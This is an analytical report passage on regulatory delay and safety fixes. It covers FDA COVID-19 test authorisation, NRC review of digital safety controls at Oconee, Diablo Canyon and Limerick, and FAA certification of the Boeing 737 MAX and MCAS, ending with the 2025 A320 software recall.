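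The FDA also arranged for the National Cancer Institute, a government research body, to measure the tests' accuracy. The institute ran each test on 30 samples that contained antibodies and 80 that didn't. By early 2021 the FDA had found that two-thirds of the applications for tests the institute had evaluated lacked adequate performance data. With so few samples, the institute could measure accuracy only roughly. Even if a test gave no false positives on the 80 samples without antibodies, its true false positive rate could be as high as about 4.5%, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval.

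An error rate of that size matters when few people have had the disease. Suppose 50 people in a group of 1,000 have antibodies, and a test detects 90% of them and gives a negative result to 95% of everyone else. It will find 45 of the 50 but wrongly flag about 48 of the other 950. More than half of those who test positive will never have had the virus, and some may take risks because they think they are immune.

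The FDA had removed 167 antibody tests from its list of permitted products by November 2020. According to Precision Vaccinations' *U.S. FDA's Experience with COVID-19 Antibody Tests* (2021), which reprints parts of a second article by Shuren and Stenzel, the total was 225 by 1 February 2021. The agency had also sent 15 warning letters and put 88 firms on a list to have their goods detained at the border. These figures don't give the share of tests that were inaccurate, because companies continued to add tests after April and the FDA could remove a test because its maker hadn't applied. Nobody knows how many people made a bad decision because of a wrong result.

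### What the officials and their critics concluded

Shuren and Stenzel called the March policy on antibody tests "flawed" and wrote that, knowing what they knew later, they would not have allowed the tests to be sold without review. They wanted the government to be ready, before the next outbreak, to measure tests' accuracy itself. They also thought that authorising a few good diagnostic tests and manufacturing them in huge numbers would have been better than authorising scores of them. Pew Charitable Trusts' *COVID-19 Tests Highlight Need for Strengthened FDA Oversight and Diagnostics Legislation* (2021) also treated the episode as a reason for stronger oversight.

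Critics focus more on February 2020. *Proposal for a national diagnostics action plan for the United States* argues that the authorisation rules helped manufacturers but slowed the laboratories, whose tests are usually the first available in an outbreak. It proposes an emergency process that leaves those tests unrestricted.

Each side is generalising from the error that supports its case. The officials' preference for a few good tests is sensible, but in February the country had one authorised test and it didn't work. Under the critics' approach, a future outbreak could begin with many tests like the 82 that had problems. The HHS Office of Inspector General suggested looking into a compromise, in which the government would certify good laboratories before an emergency and let them use their own tests as soon as they had checked them. Like a pre-agreed change plan, this would move the review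 to a time when delay does little harm. The Inspector General also suggested a central programme to check tests, so that each developer wouldn't have to find its own samples.

### When each day costs more than the last

The break-even model assumes that a defect injures the same number of people every day. An epidemic doesn't behave like that. If the daily harm starts at h and doubles every d days, the total harm over a wait of T days is

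h · (d / ln 2) · (2^(T/d) − 1)

Suppose the lack of a test causes one avoidable infection a day at first, and that this number doubles every three days. A wait of 18 days then costs about 273 infections, where the constant-harm version would give 18. Three more days bring the total to about 550, so the last three days cost as much as the first 18. (The doubling time is only an illustration, and real growth slows once people start avoiding each other.)

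In February, then, the FDA was strict about diagnostic tests, for which delay did the most harm. A diagnostic test that misses one infection in five is still far better than no test, as long as doctors don't treat a negative result as proof that the patient isn't infected. In March the FDA was lenient about antibody tests, even though a few weeks of review would have done little harm, since few patients' treatment depended on knowing whether they had already had the virus. The FDA had judged correctly that antibody tests were less urgent, but it took this as a reason to skip the review when it was a better reason to make companies wait.

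Most safety fixes are less urgent than a diagnostic test in a new epidemic. A faulty valve in an infusion pump injures people at a fairly steady rate, and hospitals can keep using the old pump, with a warning, while they wait for the new one. Conditions in 2020 were also unusual. Only 28% of the test developers who answered the Inspector General's survey had ever taken a product through FDA approval or clearance. The FDA's microbiology staff, who handle about 100 test applications in a normal year, received more than 100 a month for three months in a row. The FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization Assessment*, commissioned from the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, attributes much of the trouble to this volume, inexperienced developers and shortages of materials. A high rate of faulty tests under those conditions is weak evidence of how often an established manufacturer's repair would go wrong.

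Nearly all of these tests were also new products. The clearest safety fix was the decision to drop N3, and the CDC had unusual help with it. The CDC and FDA were talking every day, and an FDA official told the Inspector General that reviewers were on standby through the weekends. A pump company with a new valve can't expect that much help from the FDA in an ordinary year.

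## Replacing analogue safety controls in US nuclear plants

Owners of American nuclear plants had been trying to replace analogue controls with digital ones for more than 30 years when Nuclear News published *How the NRC modernized its digital I&C infrastructure* in 2021, and much of the fleet still relies on the old equipment. The largest of these changes need prior approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and some engineers blame that requirement for the slow progress.

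### What the controls do

A plant's instrumentation and control systems measure conditions such as temperature and pressure and operate equipment in response. Nuclear Engineering International describes the two most important of these systems at Oconee, a three-reactor plant in South Carolina. The reactor protection system monitors the core and, if a reading passes a safe limit, shuts the reactor down by inserting its control rods. The engineered safeguards system starts emergency equipment, such as the pumps that inject cooling water.

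Until 2011 both systems at Oconee ran on 1970s electronics, which handle readings as voltages in fixed circuits and use no software. Hunton, Herrell and colleagues (2022) write in *Safety-Related Instrumentation and Control Pilot Upgrade*, an Idaho National Laboratory paper, that safety controls of this age have performed "admirably". But spare parts are increasingly scarce and expensive, and fewer people know how to maintain the equipment.

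Digital systems can test themselves continuously, so staff can learn of a fault when it happens rather than at the next scheduled check. They can also reduce unnecessary shutdowns, which cost the owner revenue and place demands on the plant's cooling equipment. Oconee had several such shutdowns in the 1990s because its analogue controls had weak points where a single failure could cause trouble. Its new protection system has four separate channels and shuts the reactor down when any two detect a problem, so one faulty channel can neither cause a shutdown nor prevent one.

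### The same fault in every channel

Redundant channels protect a plant only if they fail independently. Suppose each of the four channels has a one-in-1,000 chance (p = 0.001) of missing a real emergency. The system fails if at least three of them miss it, which has a probability of about

4p³ = 0.000000004

or one in 250 million. Now suppose there is also a one-in-100,000 chance that the software contains an error that blinds all four channels at once. The system's chance of failure rises to about one in 100,000, which is 2,500 times as high. Adding a fifth channel with the same software would make almost no difference.

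Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Analogue channels can also share a design flaw, but their parts mostly wear out at different times. Channels that run the same software have the same errors from the day the plant installs it.

In 1994, staff at Turkey Point, a Florida plant that was an early user of digital equipment, found an error of this kind while testing the load sequencers, which start emergency equipment in the right order after an accident. A sequencer could fail to respond to a real emergency signal if the signal arrived during certain self-tests. All four sequencers had the same error, and the self-testing meant to make them more reliable had introduced it. No emergency happened while the error was there, and one case doesn't show how common such errors are. But the NRC later concluded from experience that quality assurance alone "has not been adequately effective at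 preventing common cause failures", in a statement quoted by Nuclear Engineering International.

The NRC had already adopted a policy on the problem in 1993, after the staff paper SECY-93-087. An applicant had to assume that a software error would disable a safety function, then work through each accident in the plant's safety analysis without that function. If the result was unacceptable, the plant needed another way to perform the function that was unlikely to have the same error, such as a backup built with different technology. It also needed separate manual controls in the control room.

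The commissioners relaxed the policy in 2023 in response to the paper SECY-22-0076. Applicants can now use risk analysis to argue that a particular shared fault is too unlikely, or would do too little harm, to justify a full backup. The NRC's *Modernizing the Regulatory Infrastructure for Digital I&C* lists this among several recent changes meant to make digital upgrades easier.

### Which changes need permission

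The NRC's rule 10 CFR 50.59 lets a plant make many changes without asking the NRC first. Engineers first check whether a change affects anything the plant's safety analysis relies on. If it does, they answer eight questions. Four are about whether the change would cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of accidents, in the likelihood that important equipment will malfunction, or in the consequences of either. Two are about whether it could cause a new type of accident, or a malfunction whose result nobody has analysed. The other two are about the limits on the barriers that contain radioactive material, and the methods of calculation in the safety analysis.

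If the answer to any question is yes, the owner must apply for a licence amendment, which is a form of prior approval. It must also apply to change the technical specifications, which are the operating limits and testing schedules in the plant's licence. Many digital upgrades require such a change, because the licence prescribes the manual tests that self-testing is supposed to replace.

The question about unanalysed malfunctions is a particular problem for software. A plant might have two separate analogue controllers, each running one cooling pump, which the owner wants to replace with digital controllers that break down a tenth as often but share the same software. A software error could then stop both pumps at once. If the safety analysis never considered that, the owner would have to apply. The eight questions test whether anything gets worse, and a large improvement on one doesn't make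 up for a small deterioration on another.

Owners therefore have a reason to choose small changes that pass the test, much as aircraft makers have a reason to keep a new model similar to an old one. NRC (2026) acknowledges that plants have used the flexibility in the rules to make "targeted digital upgrades". Some of these upgrades may be avoidance, but a small upgrade is often all that a plant needs.

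### Oconee

Oconee was the first American plant to convert both of its main protection systems to digital. The dates below come from Duke Energy's *License Amendment Request for Reactor Protective System/Engineered Safeguards Protective System Digital Upgrade* (2008), NRC (2010), and Nuclear Engineering International's articles on the approval and, later, the installation.

| Date | What happened |
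|---|---|
| May 2000 | The NRC accepts Teleperm XS, the digital platform that Oconee will use, for US plants in general |
| 2003 | Duke Energy, Oconee's owner, approves the project internally |
| 2006 | Duke applies to the NRC, then withdraws because the supplier is still designing the system |
| 31 January 2008 | Duke applies again and asks for a decision within a year |
| January 2010 | The NRC approves the change |
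| June 2011 | Duke installs the system in Unit 1 |
| 2012 | Unit 3 follows |
| December 2013 | Unit 2 follows |

The review took two years, one more than Duke had asked for. Duke had planned to convert Unit 1 in autumn 2009, during a refuelling shutdown, which is when owners replace protection systems. The NRC's decision came a few months too late for that shutdown, and the next one was in spring 2011, so the new system arrived about 20 months late. At a nuclear plant, T in the break-even model therefore increases in jumps, because missing a shutdown by a week can add a year and a half to the wait.

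Duke might have missed the 2009 date even with a faster regulator, because it was still sending the NRC supporting information that December. Duke sent 142 documents and 16 supplements, and the NRC carried out four audits, including two at a test site in Germany. In Nuclear Engineering International, H.M. Hashemian attributes the slow review mainly to Duke and its French supplier, Areva. He says they had not followed the NRC's long-standing guidance or given it enough information to judge the alternatives they proposed. For example, Areva wanted to check the software with a simulation tool that the NRC had never reviewed. The NRC refused, but later accepted factory tests to avoid more delay. Hashemian's criticism of the industry is notable because he runs a company that develops monitoring technology for nuclear plants.

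The NRC also contributed to the delay. It had never reviewed a complete digital replacement, and it was issuing new guidance while Duke was trying to follow the old guidance. Its approval of the platform in 2000 was meant to save time, but general approvals like this one become less useful the longer they go unused, and Areva had to explain the changes it had made to the product since then.

The 1993 policy probably changed the design before the review began. In its 2008 application, Duke promised to install separate backup systems that could start the high-pressure and low-pressure injection of cooling water if the new software failed. These backups made the project bigger. The extra work came from the safety standard rather than the paperwork, but it can deter an owner just as much.

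### Diablo Canyon

Pacific Gas and Electric applied on 26 October 2011 to replace part of the protection system at Diablo Canyon, a two-reactor plant in California. NRC's *Diablo Canyon Power Plant, Units 1 and 2* (2016) records the approval on 21 December 2016, after more than five years and 21 supplementary letters. The existing equipment, called Eagle 21, was already digital. Its replacement combined two different technologies, partly so that one fault would be less likely to disable all of it.

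PG&E never installed it. In June 2016, six months before the approval, it had announced that it would close the plant by 2025, and it cancelled the project. California later decided to keep the reactors running until 2030, and PG&E reconsidered. *Report on Fact-Finding Meeting with DCPP* (Budnitz, Wardell and McWhorter, 2023), written for the plant's independent safety committee, states that PG&E chose to keep Eagle 21. Westinghouse had started making spare parts again, and PG&E worried that a "first of a kind" system might fail early because nobody had run one before.

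The plant's short remaining life is a simpler explanation for the cancellation than the NRC's five-year review. In 2013 the safety committee had called the replacement prudent for reliability, maintenance and nuclear safety, and had expected the NRC to approve it by the end of 2014. The late approval didn't hold up the work, because PG&E wasn't planning to install the new system until 2019. By then, the system would have had only about six years of use before the planned closure. Still, an earlier approval might have led PG&E to spend more on the project before it decided to close the plant.

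The NRC renewed Diablo Canyon's licence for another 20 years in April 2026. Power Magazine's *NRC Extends Operating License for California's Diablo Canyon Nuclear Plant* reports that running the plant past 2030 would still require action by state lawmakers. Until they act, PG&E has little reason to reopen the decision.

### Limerick

The newest large project is at Limerick, a two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania. The NRC announced on 5 January 2026 that the plant's owner, Constellation, could replace several analogue safety systems with a single digital one. Constellation (2026) puts the cost at $167 million and calls the project the first large-scale demonstration of a digital safety upgrade at an operating American plant. Oconee arguably came first, but Limerick's project is broader. It combines the functions of separate systems, including emergency cooling and control of the valves that seal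 off the reactor building, and modernises the control room.

The Limerick project was meant to show that licensing had become easier. The NRC had worked with the industry on the Alternate Review process, a streamlined procedure that lets it approve a design before the supplier has finished and tested the software. That would have helped Duke in 2006, but owners were still reluctant to be the first to use it for a major safety system. The Department of Energy offered $50 million towards the project, and Idaho National Laboratory published much of the preparatory work so that other plants could copy it.

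The subsidy makes economic sense because the first owner pays to find out what the NRC will accept and every later applicant benefits, so each owner would prefer somebody else to go first. But the first review on this scale under the streamlined process took longer than Oconee's. Constellation had applied by August 2023, so its review lasted at least 28 months.

The conversion is not finished either. When Constellation announced the approval, it said it would install the system in phases during upcoming refuelling shutdowns, but it gave no completion date.

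### Did licensing prevent the upgrades?

Hunton, England and colleagues (2023), in *Pilot Business Case Analysis for Digital Infrastructure*, wrote that licensing barriers had "largely precluded" modernisation of the main safety controls, but that collaboration between the industry and the NRC had since largely removed them. The three projects allow a rough test of this account.

| Plant | Reactors | Length of successful review | Result |
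|---|---|---|---|
| Oconee | 3 | 24 months | Installed 2011–2013 |
| Diablo Canyon | 2 | 62 months | Approved, cancelled |
| Limerick | 2 | At least 28 months | Approved January 2026, installation to follow |

The United States has more than 90 operating reactors, but only three had fully replaced their analogue safety controls by the end of 2013. Some others have digital versions of individual safety systems, such as the valve controls at Wolf Creek in Kansas. "Largely precluded" is a fair description of the result, but it is harder to establish whether licensing was the cause.

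The best evidence that compliance slowed the replacement of protection systems comes from Duke's Oconee plant. Between 1998 and 2008, Duke completed eight digital upgrades there, including the controls for the main turbine and the control rod drives. Power Magazine reports that upgrades to non-safety systems could go ahead without a change to the licence, while the protection systems needed the NRC's approval. The protection systems took ten years from internal approval to the last installation. The comparison isn't perfect, because protection systems are harder to design and bring in less money. They mostly help in an accident that will probably never happen, whereas better turbine controls prevent shutdowns that cost revenue.

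Foreign experience also suggests that the technology was ready. By 2010, according to Nuclear Engineering International, all-digital protection systems were running in France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Sweden, Switzerland and the UK, among other countries. Areva said in early 2014 that nearly 80 reactors had installed or ordered its system. But these examples include plants built with digital controls, such as Sizewell B in England, and designing a new plant around software is easier than fitting software into an old one. Foreign regulators were cautious too. The UK required a hardwired backup at Sizewell B, and Finland required one at its new Olkiluoto 3 reactor. In late 2009, just before the NRC approved Oconee, regulators in France, the UK and Finland were questioning whether the parts of Areva's system were independent of one another.

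Money explains at least part of the shortage of upgrades. Hunton, England and colleagues report that cheap natural gas and subsidised renewables reduced nuclear plants' income for years. They estimate that digital upgrades at Comanche Peak, a two-reactor plant in Texas, would take 17.8 years to pay for themselves. The net gain would be $74 million if the plant ran for another 30 years and $685 million if it ran for another 50. These figures are only illustrative, because the researchers altered the financial data to protect the owner's confidential information. With that payback period, an owner with ten years left on its licence would lose money even if the NRC approved the change immediately.

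Limerick's licences run until 2044 and 2049, according to World Nuclear News' *US NRC approves Limerick digital retrofit project*, so its owner has more time to recover the cost. A long review leaves fewer years in which the new system could save money, and an unpredictable one makes lenders and managers demand a higher return. The laboratory's claim that the barriers have largely gone is therefore premature. One approval after more than two years shows that the new process can work, but owners will learn more from how long the second and third reviews take.

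### Are the analogue systems less safe?

Regulation is delaying safety here only if the old controls are more dangerous than the new ones, and nobody has produced measurements showing that they are. Hunton, England and colleagues divide the benefits of replacing safety controls into labour savings, material savings, and revenue that the plant would otherwise lose in unplanned shutdowns, with no category for fewer accidents. The NRC reported in 2025 that all operating plants "continue to operate safely", although it was not comparing analogue equipment with digital.

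Nuclear plant accidents are too rare for a simple count to settle the question. Researchers would need to compare how often each type of protection system fails on demand, which is difficult because few reactors have been converted. Areva said the first two systems at Oconee worked "as designed with no issues", but Areva supplied them, and they had been running for about two years.

In the break-even model, the harm from each day of waiting (h) may therefore be close to zero, while the harm from a bad change (B) could be enormous, so even a slow review is easy to defend. But h will probably rise as spare parts run out, plants have to repair old circuits with whatever they can find, and the engineers who understand those circuits retire. A supplier can sometimes reverse this by making parts again, as happened at Diablo Canyon. An owner that can't count on that has to apply to replace its equipment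 years before it becomes unreliable.

### New laws and deadlines

Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024 to make nuclear licensing more efficient. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to set fixed deadlines, including 18 months for a decision on a new reactor and a year for a decision on letting an existing one keep running. The agency has changed its rules quickly since then:

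- In April 2026 NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) loosened the rules for the hearings that some licences require.
- In July it proposed a package of 17 measures that, as Power Magazine describes it, covers how owners build, modify and operate reactors.
- In September it proposed further changes for existing plants as well as new ones. Hale (2026), in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, lists less routine reporting and record-keeping among them.
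- In October it finalised a rule that lets applicants reuse safety evidence from government demonstration reactors, which Hale (2026), in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*, calls the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the order.
- In November it narrowed the work of its independent committee of reactor safety experts to new and safety-significant issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

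Most of this is about licensing new reactors. The September proposal is more relevant to existing plants, because less routine paperwork could give engineers more time to look for faults. It would also revise the rules for reporting defects and minor events. Regulators use those reports to spot problems that several plants share, so the benefit depends on which reports would no longer be required.

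It is too early to say whether the reforms have shortened reviews of digital upgrades. The NRC approved Limerick's upgrade seven months after the executive order, but Constellation had applied before either the order or the Act existed. The NRC issued the July and September packages as proposals, so they can't have sped up the Limerick decision. The next application to replace a whole protection system will be a better test.

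## Design changes and software fixes on airliners

Aircraft makers have much the same reason as nuclear plant owners to keep changes small. Boeing kept the 737 MAX close to earlier 737s so that it could build on an existing approval and airlines would not have to retrain pilots in simulators. The new model had flight-control software that Boeing left out of the pilots' manual. That software contributed to two crashes less than five months apart, which killed all 346 people on board.

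### Type certificates and the changed product rule

A type certificate is a regulator's approval of an aircraft's design, issued in the United States by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Every aircraft built under it must match that design. A maker that wants to produce a new version, called a derivative, can usually apply to amend the existing certificate. The federal regulation *§ 21.19 Changes requiring a new type certificate* (eCFR) requires a new one only if the change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate practically the whole design.

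A derivative doesn't automatically keep the safety standards of the original. eCFR's *§ 21.101 Designation of applicable regulations*, known as the changed product rule, starts by requiring the change, and any areas it affects, to meet the standards in force when the maker applies. The maker may use older standards in three situations:

- The FAA finds that the change is not significant.
- The change doesn't affect the part in question.
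- The change does affect the part, but the FAA finds that meeting the newer standard would add little to safety or would be impractical.

If an airliner from the 1960s gets new engines, the engines must meet today's rules, but the unchanged cabin doors can stay as they were. A reasonable safety argument for this is that a maker would make fewer improvements if each one meant modernising the whole aircraft.

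The rule originally required the "changed product" to comply. In 2012, the FAA reworded it to refer to the change and the areas it affects. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) explains that the new wording matched what the agency had always intended and practised.

### New engines on a 1967 design

Boeing's managers did not originally want to build the 737 MAX. In January 2011 the head of its airliner division told staff that a new small aircraft was probably the better answer to Airbus, which was fitting more efficient engines to its A320. That spring American Airlines warned Boeing that it was about to order hundreds of Airbuses. By August Boeing had decided to put new engines on the 737 instead, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

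Democratic staff wrote the House report, which often reads as a case against Boeing, but it quotes extensively from the company's internal emails. Boeing disputes some of the report's conclusions.

The 737 sits close to the ground, so the larger engines had to go further forward and higher on the wings. Their position made the nose more likely to pitch up in some conditions, which could lead to a stall, where the wings lose lift. In one test manoeuvre, the control column also didn't resist the pilot's pull as smoothly as the FAA required. Boeing considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, but they didn't solve the problem. It then chose software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

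In July 2012, the FAA found that the 737 MAX was a significant change from the previous 737 under the changed product rule. Boeing's own submission listed 201 significant differences between the two. Boeing therefore had to meet current standards or argue for exceptions.

One exception concerned the system that alerts pilots to faults. Newer airliners have a central display that lists faults and helps the crew decide which to deal with first. The 737 lacked one, and its existing alerts would not have met the latest standard. In a 2012 presentation, Boeing staff planned to argue that a modern system would cost too much for the safety it added. They also warned that installing one could significantly affect pilot training. The FAA accepted the argument, which left the 737 as the only Boeing airliner then in production without such a system. Some experts think one would have reduced the pilots'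 confusion during both crashes.

### The price of a simulator session

When an airline adds a new version of an aircraft, the FAA decides how much extra training its pilots need, on a scale from Level A to Level E. At Level A, pilots may only have to read a bulletin. Level B can involve a computer course and a short test, and Level E requires a full flight simulator or the aircraft itself.

Boeing made it a design objective to keep the MAX at Level B. In 2011 it agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if Southwest's pilots could not fly the old and new models interchangeably. The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated that Boeing made $12–15 million on each MAX, so the payment would have been about 7–8% of its profit on a Southwest aircraft. Boeing also agreed to cover extra training costs if the FAA required simulator sessions. By July 2014, more than two years before the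 FAA decided, Boeing was publicly promising airlines that pilots wouldn't need simulator sessions. The course the FAA approved took about two hours.

The committee found that Boeing left out synthetic airspeed, a way of estimating speed that can reveal a faulty sensor, partly because it might have led to simulator training, which Boeing aimed to avoid. This is fairly clear evidence that the prospect of a training requirement discouraged a safety feature, although cost and the production schedule also influenced the decision.

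Boeing staff warned in the minutes of a 2013 meeting that if they emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be greater certification and training impact". They agreed to describe it to outsiders as an addition to the speed trim system, an existing function that also moved the stabiliser. Boeing says it never hid MCAS, and that it repeatedly named the system to regulators and called it new. Both accounts can be true, because Boeing could have disclosed MCAS and still described it in a way that attracted little attention.

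### How MCAS changed

As first designed, MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at high speed in unusual manoeuvres. Test pilots then found that the 737 MAX also handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. On 30 March 2016, senior managers approved a version that worked at lower speeds and could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees, more than four times as far.

Just over three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight manual. The official who agreed didn't know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the technical pilot knew about it.

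MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS would push the nose down, and it could do so again after the pilot had raised the nose. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded the finding in six internal documents but didn't send it to the FAA.

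Boeing had already put a safer version of MCAS on a military tanker. That version used at least two sensors, acted only once per activation, and switched off if the pilot pulled back on the control column.

### Too much certification, or too little?

Critics of heavy regulation could argue, with some justification, that costly certification persuaded Boeing to stretch a 1967 design instead of building a better aircraft. The emails show staff choosing both features and words to avoid triggering more review and training. But Boeing also wanted to avoid the time and cost of designing a new aircraft while Airbus took its customers, and it would have faced that problem under any certification rules. The committee doesn't separate the cost of certification from the other costs of a new aircraft.

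There is stronger evidence that review was too weak. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX to Boeing, where employees called authorised representatives checked compliance on the agency's behalf. In an internal survey that month, 39% of the representatives who took part said they had experienced "undue influence". The FAA at first reserved approval of the safety analysis covering the stabiliser for its own staff, but delegated that approval to Boeing in December 2016, three months before it certified the aircraft. The agency prepared 88 papers on particular certification issues, none specifically about MCAS.

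After the crashes, the FAA set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. According to the extracts in the House report, the panel concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed product rule, but that the process did not adequately consider how changes combine or how they affect the crew. It criticised the process for focusing on the change and the areas it affects, which reflected wording the FAA had adopted in 2012. It also found that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, through groups that weren't in contact with one another. The panel thought the agency's engineers would probably have examined the system more closely if they had known the details.

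It is less clear that a new type certificate would have helped. A special committee appointed by the US transportation secretary asked a range of experts whether a new certificate would have brought more scrutiny or a safer aircraft, and all said no. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX called this view "utterly incorrect", because Boeing had used the amended certificate to avoid newer standards. The engineer has a good point about the alerting system. But a new certificate would not have made the FAA notice that MCAS lacked a second sensor if the same people had reviewed the same fragmented documents.

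Boeing stood to lose a lot of money if the FAA decided that MCAS, flight-control software on the 737 MAX, required simulator training, and Boeing also controlled much of the information on which the FAA based that decision. Cheaper simulator training would have given Boeing less reason to withhold information, and independent reviewers would have made withholding it harder. The case for less review is weak, because MCAS passed a review that was already lenient.

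### From the first crash to the return to service

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 29 October 2018 | Lion Air flight 610 crashes in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board |
| 7 November 2018 | The FAA issues an emergency directive telling pilots how to respond, without mentioning MCAS |
| 10 November 2018 | Boeing describes MCAS in a message to airlines |
| 10 March 2019 | Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashes, killing all 157 people on board |
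| 13 March 2019 | The FAA grounds the MAX, after every other major regulator |
| June 2019 | FAA pilots testing the revised software find another fault |
| January 2020 | Boeing recommends simulator training for all MAX pilots |
| 6 August 2020 | The FAA publishes its proposed list of required changes |
| 18 November 2020 | The FAA lets the MAX fly again once airlines have made the changes |

The day before the Lion Air aircraft crashed, a mechanic fitted it with a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor that was faulty. On the next flight, MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot riding in the cockpit told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain didn't record this in the maintenance log. The next crew counteracted MCAS more than 20 times before they lost control. The Indonesian accident report noted that pilots who didn't know about MCAS could mistake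 it for the ordinary speed trim system.

The deadliest delay came between the two crashes. Boeing began revising MCAS after the first, but airlines were still flying the MAX with the old software when the second happened 132 days later. An FAA analysis in December 2018 estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if uncorrected. In the meantime, the agency relied on instructions to pilots, which protected passengers only if the pilots diagnosed the problem within seconds, amid several other alarms.

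It is hard to say how much of those 132 days was due to regulation. The Wall Street Journal reported that a partial US government shutdown had held up work on the software for five weeks, but the FAA denied this. Either way, the FAA could have grounded the aircraft in November.

The day after the second crash, the FAA said it expected to require the revised software by April 2019. That version compared both sensors, activated only once each time the angle became too steep, and could not overpower the pilot. It would probably have prevented both accidents. The review took 19 months longer than the FAA had expected, partly because reviewers found other problems.

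In June 2019, FAA pilots testing rare flight-control computer failures in a simulator found that a microprocessor fault could move the stabiliser dangerously, and that a pilot might not recover in time. Boeing then redesigned the software so that the aircraft's two flight-control computers checked each other. Engineers also found wire bundles so close together that a short circuit could move the stabiliser. Boeing argued that older 737s had flown safely for years with the same arrangement, but the FAA required the company to separate the bundles.

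With an April 2019 release, the MAX would therefore have been much safer than the original, but known types of failure would have remained uncorrected, and pilots would not have had simulator training. Judging by Boeing's argument about the wiring, the remaining risk was probably small. But there was little reason to accept it, because grounding had reduced the daily harm (h in the break-even model) to almost nothing. The cost of a long review was financial, with Southwest reportedly losing $67,000 a day on each of its 34 MAX aircraft, or about $2.3 million a day in total.

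### The alert that Boeing left broken

Another fault in the MAX went unrepaired for over a year. The FAA played no part in the delay, because Boeing hadn't told it about the fault. An "AOA Disagree" message, standard on every MAX, was supposed to appear when the two angle-of-attack sensors differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds, but it didn't work on most of the planes.

An earlier software fix had disabled the Boeing 737 MAX's angle-of-attack disagreement message on most of the aircraft. In 2015 Boeing asked its supplier, now called Collins Aerospace, to stop the message from appearing when a sensor was giving no valid data. Collins did this by making the message depend on a separate angle-of-attack dial, an optional extra that more than 80% of the aircraft lacked. Boeing tested the new software, confirmed that the original problem had gone and accepted the software without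 noticing that the message now required the dial.

Boeing discovered the fault in August 2017, three months after airlines began flying the MAX. It decided that the missing message didn't affect safety and postponed the repair until 2020, when it planned to update the software for a larger model. A Boeing employee who checked compliance for the FAA agreed. Boeing drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. A manual it supplied to Lion Air a year later still described the message as working. By the time of the Lion Air crash, about 200 aircraft had the fault.

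After the crash, Boeing brought forward the repair, which it had planned to wait nearly three years to make. It sent Collins new requirements on 14 November 2018, and the FAA certified the software on 25 February 2019. Design, testing and approval took 103 days. The FAA may have moved unusually quickly because the accident was fatal. Having to certify each software release may encourage companies to hold small repairs until the next one, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites no evidence that this was Boeing's reason for waiting.

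A working message might not have saved either aircraft. Boeing and the FAA maintained that it wasn't critical to safety, and it didn't require any particular action from pilots. But it could have alerted the crew on the flight before the Lion Air crash, and then the mechanics, to a bad sensor.

### How a regulator can force a repair

An airworthiness directive is a legal order to correct an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft. It sets out what operators must inspect, replace or do differently, and by when. An aircraft that hasn't complied by the deadline may not fly. The FAA normally publishes a proposal and takes comments first, as it did in August 2020, but it can make an emergency directive binding almost at once.

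The maker also has to submit a design change for approval if the FAA finds that only a design change will correct the problem and asks for one. The rules are much weaker when a change would improve safety but the existing aircraft isn't officially unsafe. In that case, the maker "may submit" the change, according to the eCFR text of § 21.99. The change still needs approval, and the maker has to give operators information about it only once the FAA has approved it.

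Much therefore depends on whether the regulator calls a condition unsafe. In February 2019 an FAA board decided that the missing "AOA Disagree" message was not an unsafe condition. The FAA later said that Boeing had been required to deliver aircraft with a working message, because it was part of the approved design. But an agency can't enforce that requirement if nobody tells it about the fault.

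### Six thousand Airbuses in a weekend

The A320 recall of November 2025 shows how quickly a directive can work. On 30 October a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down without a command from the pilots. The crew diverted to Tampa, where at least 15 people went to hospital. Airbus traced the problem to a computer that controls the elevators and ailerons, which make the aircraft climb, descend and roll. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt the computer's data when it ran a recent software version.

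On Friday 28 November, Airbus told airlines to act immediately, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued an emergency directive. From the end of Saturday, an affected aircraft could not carry passengers until its operator had installed a computer with the earlier software. The FAA issued a matching order. The recall covered about 6,000 aircraft, more than half of the A320 family in service.

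For most of the affected aircraft, the repair meant reinstalling earlier software, which took two or three hours. Early estimates suggested that up to about 1,000 older aircraft would need new hardware, leaving around 5,000 that needed only the software change. By Monday 1 December, Airbus reported that fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the repair.

Regulation did not delay the Airbus fix and probably sped it up. The work fell on the weekend after Thanksgiving, one of the busiest of the year for American airlines, and without the directive an airline might have waited until Monday. The directive also prevented any airline from gaining by flying while its competitors stopped. But Airbus had already told its customers to act, so many of them would have done so without an order. Finding the cause took 29 days, far longer than installing the repair.

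The recall went quickly largely because regulators had already approved the earlier software and airlines had used it for years, so nobody had to work out whether the fix would introduce a new fault. The MAX had no such version to return to, because MCAS had been on the aircraft since its first passenger flight and the aircraft didn't meet the FAA's handling rules without it.

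## Optional safety equipment in small aircraft

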